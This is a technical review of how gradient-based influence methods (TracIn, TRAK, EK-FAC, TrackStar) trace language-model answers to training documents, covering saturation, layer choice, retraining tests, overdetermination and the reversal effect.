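The main cause is saturation, which has left A's answer token with so little gradient that almost any other text outweighs it. The unequal amounts of unrelated text matter less, since B would still score 0.33 if it had as much as A. Unit normalisation can correct for saturation only if the whole document is about equally saturated, but a sentence that the model predicts well may appear in the middle of text that it predicts poorly.

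A local signal can get lost in the rest of the document, a problem Yu and colleagues call dilution. One remedy is to score the tokens separately and keep only the highest scores.

A long document can also score higher because of its irrelevant tokens, since their gradients are rarely at an exact right angle to the query's. If each token in a 2,000-token passage adds only 0.001 to the dot product, the total is 2.0, nearly five times B's. If each token's gradient has a length of 0.5 and the gradients point in almost unrelated directions, the whole gradient is about 22 long, and the score after unit normalisation is 0.09. The passage would rank above A even though none of its tokens matches the query well. Chang and colleagues suspect that such small matches add up in the long or repetitive passages that their method sometimes ranks first.

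### Which layers to compare

The calculation above covers only the output layer, but a similar one applies to the tables of weights deeper in the network. There, the gradient for each token is the layer's input times an error signal that the later layers pass back. Each of these layers therefore has its own error match and context match, and the full score adds up their contributions over all layers and tokens. The error signal in these layers depends on how the network processes the text as well as on the answer, so two texts with the same answer can have different error signals.

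To save time, many earlier studies used only the last layer. Yeh and colleagues argue that this is a poor choice. In a small network that sorts news stories by topic, they found that the average cosine between the gradients of two different stories rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. By the last layer, the stories share many features, so each appears to have a large effect on most of the others. These effects have different signs and largely cancel out over the training set. The network's 102 bias parameters, constants that it adds regardless of the input, were an extreme case. Their gradients added up to slightly more than those of its roughly 21,000 other weights, although training had moved them only about a sixth as far.

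Yeh and colleagues instead recommend the word-embedding layer, which is the table at the input that stores a vector for each word. A text has a gradient only for the vectors of its own words, so the dot product is a sum over the words that the two texts share. This resembles BM25, but the gradients come back through the whole network and carry information about context. For the word "not", the similarity was 0.34 between two sentences in which it negates a liking for something, and −0.05 between one of these and a sentence that contains "not only".

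Yeh and colleagues tested the recommendation by removing between 10 and 100 of the top-ranked examples and retraining BERT, an older kind of language model that they used as a classifier. On toxic comments, the model's score for the correct class fell by 0.100 on average when they ranked examples using the word-embedding layer, and by 0.013 when they used the last layer. On news topics, the falls were 0.166 and 0.021. These differences are large, but each model produced a single label for a whole text, and Yeh and colleagues caution that their finding about the last layer may not apply to models that generate text.

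Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the explanation. They added wrong labels to training sets for language tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence, and retrained. How much a layer's gradients cancelled out had little or no correlation with the retrained model's accuracy. In most of the larger models, early and middle attention layers gave the best results. (Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text.) The last layer usually did worst when they averaged the scores, but with a voting scheme it rose from twelfth place to joint first on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

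Finding wrong labels is a different task from tracing facts. For facts, Akyürek and colleagues got their best TracIn results from the word-embedding layer, while Chang and colleagues left that layer out and used all the others. No study has settled which layers are best for tracing facts. Gradient scores favor documents with shared words partly because of the word-embedding layer, and documents with shared answers partly because of the output layer.

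The calculation also leaves out the Hessian. An inverse Hessian reduces the weight of directions in which many training examples have large gradients, and a common template is likely to produce such directions. A shared template alone should therefore raise the score less in methods that use an inverse Hessian, and Chang and colleagues adapted their method to reduce the effect of the templates in their queries. But with a general Hessian, the score no longer separates into an error match and a context match, so the three-city example can't show how much the correction would reduce the template's effect.

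### When a high score is correct

Document B never mentions Lena Vogt, but at this point in training it helps the query more than document A, which states the fact. In the three-city model, a single step of size 0.1 on B, applied to the output layer, raises the probability of "Paris" on the query from 0.200 to 0.209. The same step on A raises it to 0.201. The uncorrected scores, which put B ahead, therefore match the effect of training.

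Theories of how whole networks learn include the same factors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024) for how a small training step on one prompt changes the predictions for another. The change depends on the output error on the first prompt and on how similar the two prompts are, measured across all the model's parameters. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) likewise uses an approximation for small changes and finds that the change in a model's logits is proportional to the gap between its predicted probabilities and the one-hot answer. A gradient score is high for a shared answer in a similar context partly because networks generalise from one such text to another.

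Shared words can have real influence too. Yeh and colleagues tested a score that kept the error match but replaced the context match with a simple measure of word overlap. Removing the top examples by this score lowered the toxic-comment model's output for the correct class by 0.067, about five times as much as removing the top examples by the last-layer version of TracIn. On a task where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the output fell by only 0.004. Word overlap found influential examples when individual words were good evidence for the label, but not when the answer depended on how the words fitted together.

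A sentence about Tomas Reyl's birthplace can therefore rank first for a query about Lena Vogt because training on it taught the model something it uses for the query, such as that "was born in" calls for a city, or that Paris is a likely one. The sentence can also rank first because the estimate is poor, which may happen when the sentence that taught the model about Vogt has a saturated gradient or lies in a long document that covers many other things. The ranking is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the training data and seeing what the model then predicts.

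## Removing the supporting documents and retraining (2023)

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) removed every labelled supporting example for 50 facts from the 2022 benchmark and fine-tuned the model again. The model still got most of the facts right. Removing the examples that their own attribution method ranked highest reduced accuracy almost three times as much, although that method was much worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state the facts.

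### How TRAK scores a document

TRAK, their method, is short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". It starts by replacing the network with a linear model that makes nearly the same predictions as long as the parameters stay close to their trained values. In this linear model a document's gradient serves as its input data, and statisticians have long had a formula for how removing one data point changes the output. The gradients have hundreds of millions of entries, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix. This shrinks each gradient to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between them. For a single model, the score is

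$$\text{TRAK}(z,q)=\phi(q)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

Here $\phi$ is the shortened gradient, $\Phi$ is a table whose rows are the training examples' shortened gradients, and $p_z$ is the probability the model gives to the training example's correct answer. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the autocorrelation of the gradients, and its inverse replaces the inverse Hessian. TRAK uses the gradient of the log-odds, which does not vanish when the model is confident, but the factor $1-p_z$ brings saturation back. TRAK also averages over several models, each trained on a different random part of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

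Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict the results of retraining. To test it, they trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and predicted the outputs for each half by summing the scores of the examples in it. On a task with two classes of images, the rank correlation between predictions and outputs was 0.50, compared with only 0.06 without the autocorrelation matrix.

For facts, they fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on FTRACE-TREX. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for their version of TracIn and 0.77 for BM25, a search formula. TracIn had done much better in 2022, but with a larger model, so the numbers are not comparable. The 2023 scores again come from small candidate sets, and Chang and colleagues later found that TRAK's MRR fell almost to zero in a search of millions of sentences.

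### The retraining test

Park and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned the facts from the labelled examples. They picked 50 facts that mT5-small got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and made three reduced training sets. The first left out the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, the second left out BM25's top 500 for each fact, and the third left out all the labelled supporting examples. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on each reduced set and measured its accuracy on the 50 facts, averaging the results over eight models.

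| Examples removed | Number removed | Share of training set | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 1.15% | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 1.16% | 10% |
| All labelled supporting examples | 10,780 | 0.69% | 12% |

With 50 facts, a fall of 34% means that the model lost 17 on average. It lost only six without the labelled examples and five without BM25's choices. The benchmark's design would suggest the opposite, because the training set without the labelled examples should have contained no direct evidence for any of the 50 facts.

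TRAK and BM25 can be compared fairly because BM25's group was larger by only 232 examples. TRAK's group, however, was 66% larger than the labelled one. If the damage grew in proportion to the number of examples, removing as many labelled examples as TRAK's would have caused a drop of about 20%, still well below TRAK's 34%. The number of examples can't have mattered much by itself, since removing BM25's much larger group did no more damage than removing the labelled one.

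A bigger problem is that Park and colleagues measured each fall from a starting point of 100%, because they had chosen facts that their fine-tuned model got right. Fine-tuning is partly random, so a second model trained on the same data will get some of those facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, they also retrained the model without removing anything, and it got only 86% of their 50 facts right. This fall of 14 points from chance alone is larger than the fall Park and colleagues found for either BM25 or the labels. The two studies used different facts, so one can't subtract the 14 points from the earlier results, but the true effect of removing the labelled examples was probably smaller than 12%. TRAK's lead of 22 points over the labels doesn't depend on the starting point, which was the same for all three groups.

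### When any one of five sentences is enough

One possible reason for the weak effect is redundancy, which Akyürek and colleagues had already suggested as a reason for TracIn's low scores. Suppose that five sentences in the training data say that Lena Vogt was born in Paris. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 if it trains on at least one of them, and 0.2 if it trains on none. Removing any one sentence leaves the probability at 0.9, so each sentence has a leave-one-out influence of zero. But removing all five lowers the probability to 0.2 and raises the loss by 1.50, so the group has a large influence even though the influences of its members add up to zero.

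Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. The victim would still have died if any one of the shots had not been fired, so a test that asks what would have happened without a given shot does not identify any single shot as a cause. David Lewis, who based the best-known theory of causation on that test, thought that people had no clear judgements about such cases and that they were therefore poor tests of a theory. Such cases are hard to avoid in training data because many documents repeat the same facts.

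Other measures, such as the Shapley value from game theory, give the five sentences some credit. The Shapley value is a document's average contribution when it is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the documents. Each of the five sentences comes before the other four in a fifth of all orders, so each gets a fifth of the 1.50, or 0.30. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) proves that, in an idealised case where one example from a group has the same effect as the whole group, leave-one-out gives every example zero and the Shapley value divides the credit equally.

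*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) points out that influence functions also split credit among examples that teach the same thing. As a result, 100 examples that teach something essential could all rank below one that teaches something minor but unique. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues that leave-one-out should not be the gold standard for attribution. TRAK partly addresses redundancy by training its models on random subsets of the data, so that some models see few or no other copies of a given example.

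Overdetermination explains why a single supporting document can have almost no influence, but not why removing all the labelled examples had so little effect. Park and colleagues removed them together, which would have lowered the probability to 0.2 in the Vogt example. If the labelled examples had been the model's only source, its accuracy should have collapsed. For most of the 50 facts, the model must have had some other source that was not removed.

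### Where the surviving answers could have come from

Park and colleagues consider errors in the benchmark's labels. Wrongly labelling an irrelevant sentence as evidence wouldn't matter, because removing it along with the real evidence doesn't help the model retain the fact, but a missing label would leave real evidence in the training set. BM25 should find many of these unlabelled sentences by the names in them, and removing the sentences it chose caused only a 10% drop.

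That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because BM25 misses some of the labelled examples. In Yu and colleagues' repeat, it selected 76% of them. So removing the examples BM25 selected probably left some labelled ones in place, while removing the labelled examples left all the unlabelled ones. If one sentence is enough to teach a fact, the model could still learn it after either removal. Removing both groups together would have been a better test. Park and colleagues doubt that label errors fully explain the result, because removing the examples TRAK selected did much more damage.

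The model could also have combined other facts. In the paper's example, one sentence says that the largest pyramid is in Giza and another says that Giza is a city in Egypt. Neither would be labeled for the question of which country has the largest pyramid, but a model that had learned both could answer it. This is more plausible for questions about countries and continents than for questions about a person's employer. But at least one of the combined sentences has to mention the subject of the query. BM25 gives a lot of weight to rare names, so for an obscure subject its top 500 results should include most of the sentences that mention it. Removing them should have left the model without a fact it needed. Combining facts within the fine-tuning data therefore probably explains only a minority of the surviving answers.

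Their remaining explanation is that the model learned from the form of the sentences. A sentence that says a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian contains nothing about Korea, but it might teach the model to call a person from Korea "Korean" because it shows how to get from a country to the right word. This matters because the test accepts an answer only if it matches the missing word, so a pretrained model that had the right information but completed the template in the wrong way would have counted as not knowing the fact.

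If the examples TRAK selected taught the model a pattern, removing them should also have lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation. Park and colleagues reported accuracy only for the 50 facts. Yu and colleagues tested other facts when they repeated the experiment, using gradient methods with a different loss. They found that removing the top-ranked examples lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations by 8 to 15 points, compared with about one point for removing the labelled examples.

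Park and colleagues do not list pretraining as a source of knowledge, but it may be the most important one. As Akyürek and colleagues had noted, mT5 had been pretrained on all of Wikipedia, which probably included most of the removed text. The model failed on all 50 facts before fine-tuning, but Park and colleagues required only that its first answer be wrong. If it gave the wrong answer, "French", a probability of 0.40 and the correct answer, "Dutch", 0.35, almost any fine-tuning that slightly favoured "Dutch" would have corrected it. The top-three rule of 2022 had partly guarded against this.

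One way to rule out pretraining as the source of an answer is to use false facts. *DATE-LM* (2025), another benchmark for attribution methods, changes facts in the training data, for example replacing "Italy" with "Canada", so the false answers can come only from the altered examples. In a retraining test, *DATE-LM* removed the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. The attribution methods reduced these answers more than the baselines did and were better at finding the altered examples. When the supporting documents were the only source of a claim, finding them was nearly the same task as finding the influential documents.

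The results on FTRACE-TREX make most sense if pretraining supplied many of the facts and fine-tuning taught the model how to state them. The labelled examples would then be largely redundant, because they repeat facts from pretraining. Examples that teach the form of the answer would be harder to replace, and gradient methods tend to rank those highly. Park and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this account, because confirming it would require repeating the pretraining without the sentences that state those facts.

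### Whether the benchmark or the method was at fault

Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low score was due to a fault in the benchmark, not in TRAK. They are right that the labelled sentences are a poor ground truth for influence, because the model keeps most of the answers when all of those sentences are removed. A method that measured influence perfectly could have a low MRR on this benchmark, and BM25 could have a high one without finding the examples that influenced the model.

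The model still got 66% of the facts right when retrained without TRAK's top 500 examples, so the experiment doesn't show that TRAK's ranking was correct. Either the examples that taught those facts were not in the top 500, or the model would have retained the facts no matter what was removed from the fine-tuning data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The test also provides little evidence about the order of the ranking. MRR depends on the position of the first supporting example in the list, while the retraining test removed up to 500 examples per fact at once, so TRAK could have ranked the most influential example 400th and done just as well. The researchers also removed the examples for all 50 facts together, so the model could have lost one fact because they removed examples that TRAK had chosen for another. The result shows that TRAK's choices as a group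 mattered more than BM25's or the labelled ones, but not that the top document in any one list was responsible for the answer.

The labels remain a reasonable ground truth for finding sources that support a statement. Park and colleagues call this task "fact tracing" and distinguish it from "behavior tracing", which means finding the data that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues similarly describe FTRACE-TREX as an attempt to find corroborating sources with methods that measure contribution.

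Some uses call for documents that both influenced the model and support its answer. Worledge and colleagues give the example of someone looking for the misleading sources behind a model's false answer. A document that states the falsehood may have had no effect on the model, and an influential document may have taught it only the form of the answer.

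## What influence functions retrieved from large language models (2023 to 2024)

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 traced facts to fine-tuning data, although the models had probably learned many of those facts in pretraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, August 2023) used influence functions to study the pretraining data of four research models from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had used models with at most 300 million parameters.

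### A Hessian small enough to invert

To approximate the Hessian, Grosse and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). It has five steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. The approximated loss then never curves downwards, and adding a small constant in every direction (damping) guarantees that an inverse exists.
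2. Treat the layers as independent, so that each layer has its own smaller table.
3. Within a layer, assume that the two factors of a token's gradient, the layer's input and the error signal from later layers, are unrelated. Two small tables then determine the large one: $A$, which records how the inputs vary together, and $S$, which does the same for the error signals.
4. Find the directions in which the inputs vary independently of each other, and likewise for the error signals. Measure how large the gradients really are along each pair of directions, and use these measurements instead of the values that step 3 implies.
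5. Split the query's gradient along the same directions and divide each part by its measured value plus the damping. Then take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores 21 million numbers for it.

The approximation also shows what the Hessian does to shared wording. If one stops after step 3 and leaves out the damping, the score for a single token in each text still splits into an error match and a context match:

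$$\left(\delta^{q\top} S^{-1}\,\delta^{d}\right)\left(a^{q\top} A^{-1}\,a^{d}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is its error signal for the query $q$ and the document $d$. The factor $A^{-1}$ should reduce the effect of a common template such as "was born in", because it gives little weight to directions in which inputs are often large.

Retraining a large model without each document was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against a substitute. They fitted the trained model to one extra document, while penalising any other change in its parameters or predictions, and measured the effect on the query. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC predicted this effect about as well as a much slower standard method and better than a plain dot product of gradients. The passages the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection with the queries.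 But Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the substitute reflects real training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests.

### Choosing the candidates

EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the Hessian, but not for the documents' gradients. Computing those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which for large models meant millions of dollars. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to deal with this cost.

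One approach was to filter the corpus with a variant of BM25 and score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most words with the query. This biases the results because the filter can exclude passages that state the fact in other words.

The other method was to score a random part of the corpus for many queries at once. A passage's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so it can be computed once and used for all of them, as long as the queries' gradients fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues found that they could compress the query gradients heavily with almost no effect on the scores. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million random passages would include ten as influential as the filter's top ten. To be safe, they scanned at least 10 million. At 512 tokens per passage, that is about 5 billion tokens, still only a fraction of the corpus.

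Some high-scoring passages got nearly all their influence from one or two tokens and often looked irrelevant. The researchers usually skipped these when choosing examples to print, though they did not know whether such passages were errors or real influences. The printed examples may therefore look more relevant than the raw rankings.

### What ranked highest for factual queries

For simple factual queries, the top 100 passages often contained the information needed to complete the sentence, regardless of model size. For "Inflation is often measured using", which is completed by "the Consumer Price Index", the smallest model's top passage came from an economics text that described this index as the most common measure of inflation. The largest model's top passage was a jumble of exam questions about economic growth that also stated the fact. For "Water is composed of", the largest model's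 top passage was about fuel cells and contained the whole query word for word, including the answer "hydrogen and oxygen".

The match was sometimes looser. For "The first President of the United States was", the most influential passage for the smallest model described the election of 1792. The extract that Grosse and colleagues print says that George Washington was the incumbent in the country's second presidential election. A reader could infer from this that he was the first president, but the extract doesn't state it.

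Model size mattered much more for other kinds of query. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model ranked five passages of meaninglessly repeated words highly. Grosse and colleagues left these out and printed a passage from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up a lift. The largest model's top passage was a worked solution to a trigonometry problem. Shared words are harder to separate from shared meaning in factual queries, because a passage that explains how economists measure inflation will usually also contain "Consumer Price Index".

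The top passage for the inflation query depended on which of the largest model's layers Grosse and colleagues used. With only the upper or only the lower third, it was about the Consumer Price Index. With only the middle third, it was a list of economic indicators that does not mention the index. For simple factual queries, most of the influence was in the upper layers, close to where the model predicts the next word.

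These are single examples. Grosse and colleagues did not count how often a top passage stated the fact, so their results can't show whether larger models rely more on supporting documents. Chang and colleagues later concluded that larger models do.

The scores were small. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by 1. The top inflation passages scored 0.122 for the smallest model and 0.055 for the largest, which corresponds to raising the probability by 13% and 6% of its value. For the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, all of the top 100 passages quoted it almost exactly, but the highest score was only 0.009. Saturation would explain this, since another copy adds little when the model already gives the sentence a high probability.

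### The same fact in reverse order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the top passages for the Washington query, a phrase like "first President of the United States" always came before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote new training texts about an invented country and calculated the influence each would have on the largest model. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the answer "Zorald Pfaff".

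| Training text | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| States the fact in various wordings, with the name after the office | High |
| Mentions the office but leaves out the name | Near zero |
| Changes the meaning | Lower |
| Has nothing to do with the query | Near zero |
| "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | Much lower |
| Puts the name first and leaves out the office | About the same as the reversed sentence |

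The reversed sentence states the same fact as the original, but removing the office from it did not change its influence, so what little influence it had must have come from the name alone. Training on the reversed sentence would raise the answer prior by making "Zorald Pfaff" slightly more likely in general, but it would not teach the model to give that name when asked about Astrobia. A second invented fact, "Gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium", showed the same pattern.

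Order also mattered for translation. When the query was an English text followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the top 100 passages also had the English first. Grosse and colleagues took one of these passages and put the Mandarin first, which lowered its score from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English added 0.096 when it came first and only 0.010 when it came second.

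These models read only from left to right. In the reversed sentence, the model has to predict "Zorald Pfaff" before it has read anything about Astrobia. It then has to predict the office from the name, which is the opposite of what the query requires. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two directions also use different parameters. The lower layers represent the words already read, while the upper layers work out the next one. Training on the reversed sentence changes how the lower layers represent Pfaff and how the upper layers predict the office. To answer the query, the lower layers have to represent the office and the upper layers have to predict Pfaff.

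"Warsaw is the city where Marie Curie was born" states the fact and would count as a supporting document on any benchmark, but it may hardly change the probability of "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in". The Einstein sentence is the opposite case, since it doesn't mention Curie's birthplace but can still affect the model's answer. BM25 ignores word order, so it would give the Warsaw sentence the same score if its words were rearranged. A gradient method that ranked the Warsaw sentence low would score lower for failing to find support, even if its estimate of influence was correct.

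Influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might still learn to reverse facts over a full training run. Training experiments suggest that models often don't. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and describes the influence scores as complementary evidence. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) tested facts about parents and their children. Models answered much better when the two names came in the same order in training and in the question. It made little difference whether the text described the relation from the parent's side or the child's, so the errors seem to come from failing to recall the name rather than from misunderstanding the relation. In this case, the low influence scores probably reflect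 a real limit of the models.

The effect may not extend to models that fill gaps in text. In the 2022 synthetic dataset, some supporting examples put the answer before the subject, and TracIn still ranked supporting examples at the top. mT5, the model tested, fills a gap using the text on both sides, so it can use a subject that comes after the answer.

### Forty factual questions for two models

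Grosse and colleagues described individual passages. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC and counted how often the top documents contained the answer to a question. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 questions that required mathematical reasoning. Both models had trained on the same pretraining data, from which the researchers randomly sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

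The queries were longer than those of earlier benchmarks. When asked about the tallest mountain, the 7B model replied with two sentences that gave Mount Everest's name, location and height. The influence scores were for the whole reply, so a document could score well by making the reply's phrasing more likely. Ruis and colleagues normalised the documents' gradients to unit length before reading the top documents.

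To search for the answers, they then wrote keywords for each question, such as "highest", "Mount Everest" and "8848", and read every document in the top 100 that contained any of them. They also used a larger model, Command R+, to look for the answer in each of the top 500 documents, and checked its selections by hand. Command R+ found every answer that the keyword search had found, and more.

| Factual questions | 7B model | 35B model |
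|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer in the top 500 | 55% (22 of 40) | 30% (12 of 40) |
| Answers found across all 40 lists | 30 | 15 |

The range of 30 to 55% that later papers quote combines results from two models, and the lower figure is for the larger one. Only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models, and many of the larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, so the figures don't show that the larger model relied less on supporting documents.

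The 40 lists for each model had 20,000 places in all. The researchers found the answer in only 30 of the documents listed for the 7B model and 15 of those for the 35B model. Even if the search missed several times as many, almost none of the top-ranked documents stated the fact. But for the question about the tallest mountain, documents with the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. Some were in other languages, including a Portuguese news report about a young climber on Everest, which would have been hard to match to an English question using BM25.

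The percentages also call for caution because Ruis and colleagues chose the questions so that each model answered half of them wrongly. The 35B model, for instance, said that the smallest member of the camel family is the dromedary. A document with the right answer doesn't support that reply and might well make it less likely. At least two of the 7B model's 22 successes must come from questions it got wrong.

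For the reasoning questions, the search found the answer only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model, although the sample contained the answers to many of the individual steps. The top-ranked documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers, for example in code that finds the slope of a line.

Ruis and colleagues also tested EK-FAC by retraining, though with fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed 2,000 of them and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy was 57% when they removed random examples, 43% when they removed those TracIn ranked highest, and 38% when they removed those EK-FAC ranked highest. The rankings identified examples that, as a group, affected accuracy. Nobody has done the equivalent test on these models' pretraining data, which would require repeating their pretraining.

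The two models' rankings were very different. For the 36 questions both models received, the correlation between their scores for the same 5 million documents averaged only 0.02. Both models answered the question about Belgium's capital in identical words, and whether a document states that Brussels is the capital doesn't depend on the model, yet the correlation for that question was only 0.19. The models may have learned from different documents, or the estimates may contain a lot of noise.

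### What a sample of the corpus leaves out

If no supporting document appears in the top 500, such documents may have ranked lower or been left out of the sample. Suppose a sample contains 1% of the corpus. If ten documents in the corpus state a fact, the sample has a 90% chance of containing none of them. With a hundred such documents, the chance is still 37%. Any particular document, including the most influential one, has a 99% chance of being left out.

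Ruis and colleagues also looked for answers in part of the remaining sample. In total, they found 73 documents that answered a factual question for the 7B model, of which 35 ranked in the top 1,000. For the 35B model, they found 17, of which 15 ranked in the top 1,000. The sample therefore contained at least 38 documents with answers for the 7B model that ranked below the top 1,000. They found only two such documents for the 35B model, which suggests that its lower success rate came mostly from a shortage of documents about its more obscure questions. Influence also varied more between factual questions than between reasoning questions, which they take as a sign that factual results depend more on which documents happen to be in the sample.

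Sampling also makes it easier for a document to rank highly. In a 1% sample, the top 500 documents would be spread over roughly the top 50,000 of the full corpus. A supporting document that ranks first in the sample might have a hundred others above it in the corpus, and those could also state the fact or only share its wording.

The same problem affects the passages that Grosse and colleagues found in their random scans, and they expected to have missed some with even more influence. Their word filter also favoured passages that shared words with the query before EK-FAC had scored anything. The word-order result avoids both problems because the researchers wrote the training texts themselves. For real facts, Chang and colleagues avoided both by searching a corpus of 160 billion tokens without sampling or filtering it first.

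## Tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus (2024)

In October 2024, Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of California, San Diego, scored all 365 million passages in an 8-billion-parameter model's training data for their influence on its answers to 5,415 factual queries. A training step on one of their method's top passages raised the probability of the right answer two and a half times as much as a step on a top passage from BM25, a keyword-based search method. But BM25 was far better at finding passages that state the fact.

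### How TrackStar scores a passage

Their method, TrackStar, combines corrections from several earlier methods. It turns every text $z$ into a list of 65,536 numbers, $G(z)$, and scores a passage by comparing its list with the query's:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

TrackStar starts with the loss gradient. It adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, but uses only the answer's tokens for a query.

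It then divides each entry by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the average squared gradient of that parameter. Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text and would otherwise dominate the dot product. If two parameters have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, a passage with the entries 20 and 0.2 ends up with 2 and 2. Adafactor, the optimizer used to train this model, already keeps a running estimate of $V$, so this correction takes almost no extra computation.

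The result still has billions of entries, too many to store for every passage, so a random projection, $P$, shortens it. TrackStar groups the model's 32 layers into eight blocks and separates the attention weights from the rest, which gives 16 tables of gradients. Multiplying each table by one random matrix on the left and another on the right shrinks it to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, so each passage is stored as 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers. The shortened gradients of the whole corpus take up 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for any query.

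This shortening adds noise. With an ordinary random projection to 65,536 numbers, two gradients at right angles typically end up with a cosine of about 0.004 or −0.004 instead of zero. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the highest cosine arising by chance would be about 0.023, so a supporting passage with a true cosine of 0.01 could rank below some of them. The results had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers for the smaller models that Chang and colleagues tested. They were still improving for the 8B model, so a longer list would probably have given better scores.

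The Hessian correction, $R$, is the autocorrelation matrix of the shortened gradients, as in TRAK. It measures how large the gradients are in each direction across many texts. TrackStar multiplies both gradients by $R^{-1/2}$, so their dot product contains $R^{-1}$, just as the influence function contains $H^{-1}$. Finally, it scales both gradients to unit length, which makes the score a cosine similarity.

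### Discounting the question template

When Chang and colleagues calculated $R$ from training passages alone, many of the top results still mimicked the template of the question. One likely reason is that a phrase such as "is located in the following country:" is rare on the web. Its direction is therefore not especially large in the training gradients, and the correction does little to reduce it. But every query about a country shares the phrase. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, calculated from the gradients of the queries:

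$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

Suppose gradients have only two directions, one for the template and one for a particular fact, and the query's gradient is (3, 1). One passage has the gradient (1, 0) because it shares only the template, and another has (0, 1) because it states the fact in other words. In the training data, the average squared gradient is 1 in both directions, so $R_{\text{train}}$ changes nothing, and the cosines are 0.95 for the template passage and 0.32 for the supporting one. Across the queries, the average squared gradient is 9 in the template direction and 0.01 in the fact direction, because few queries involve this fact. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixed values are 8.2 and 0.109. The cosines become 0.33 and 0.95, and the supporting passage ranks first.

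If the correction used the queries' matrix alone, it would divide a direction that almost no query uses by a number close to zero, and noise in that direction could then decide the ranking. In the mixed version, the divisor is never less than a tenth of its training value. Chang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the mixture mainly reduces the 1,000 or so strongest query directions out of 65,536. This gave $\lambda$ = 0.90 for Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the training corpus, whose longer passages have larger gradients. An open-source version, Bergson's *Trackstar*, also uses 1,000 directions by default.

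The mixed matrix no longer approximates the Hessian of the training loss. A passage can drop in the ranking because it helps with the template, even if training on it would make the answer more probable. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to discount is somewhat subjective.

### Models, queries and labels

The researchers trained three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on two passes through the English part of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages with 160 billion tokens. The facts came from T-REx, the same source as the 2022 benchmark, but these models predict only from left to right, so they wrote new templates that end with the answer. On the full set of 1.2 million facts, the models completed 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% correctly.

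To choose the 5,415 queries, Chang and colleagues counted how many C4 passages mention both the subject and the object of each of those facts, then drew up to 1,000 facts from each of six frequency bands. They limited facts with common answers such as "USA" and facts that all three models got wrong. As a result, the queries are not a random sample of the facts, and the 8B model answered about 71% of the queries correctly. The main results all concern the correct answer, even when the model gave a different one.

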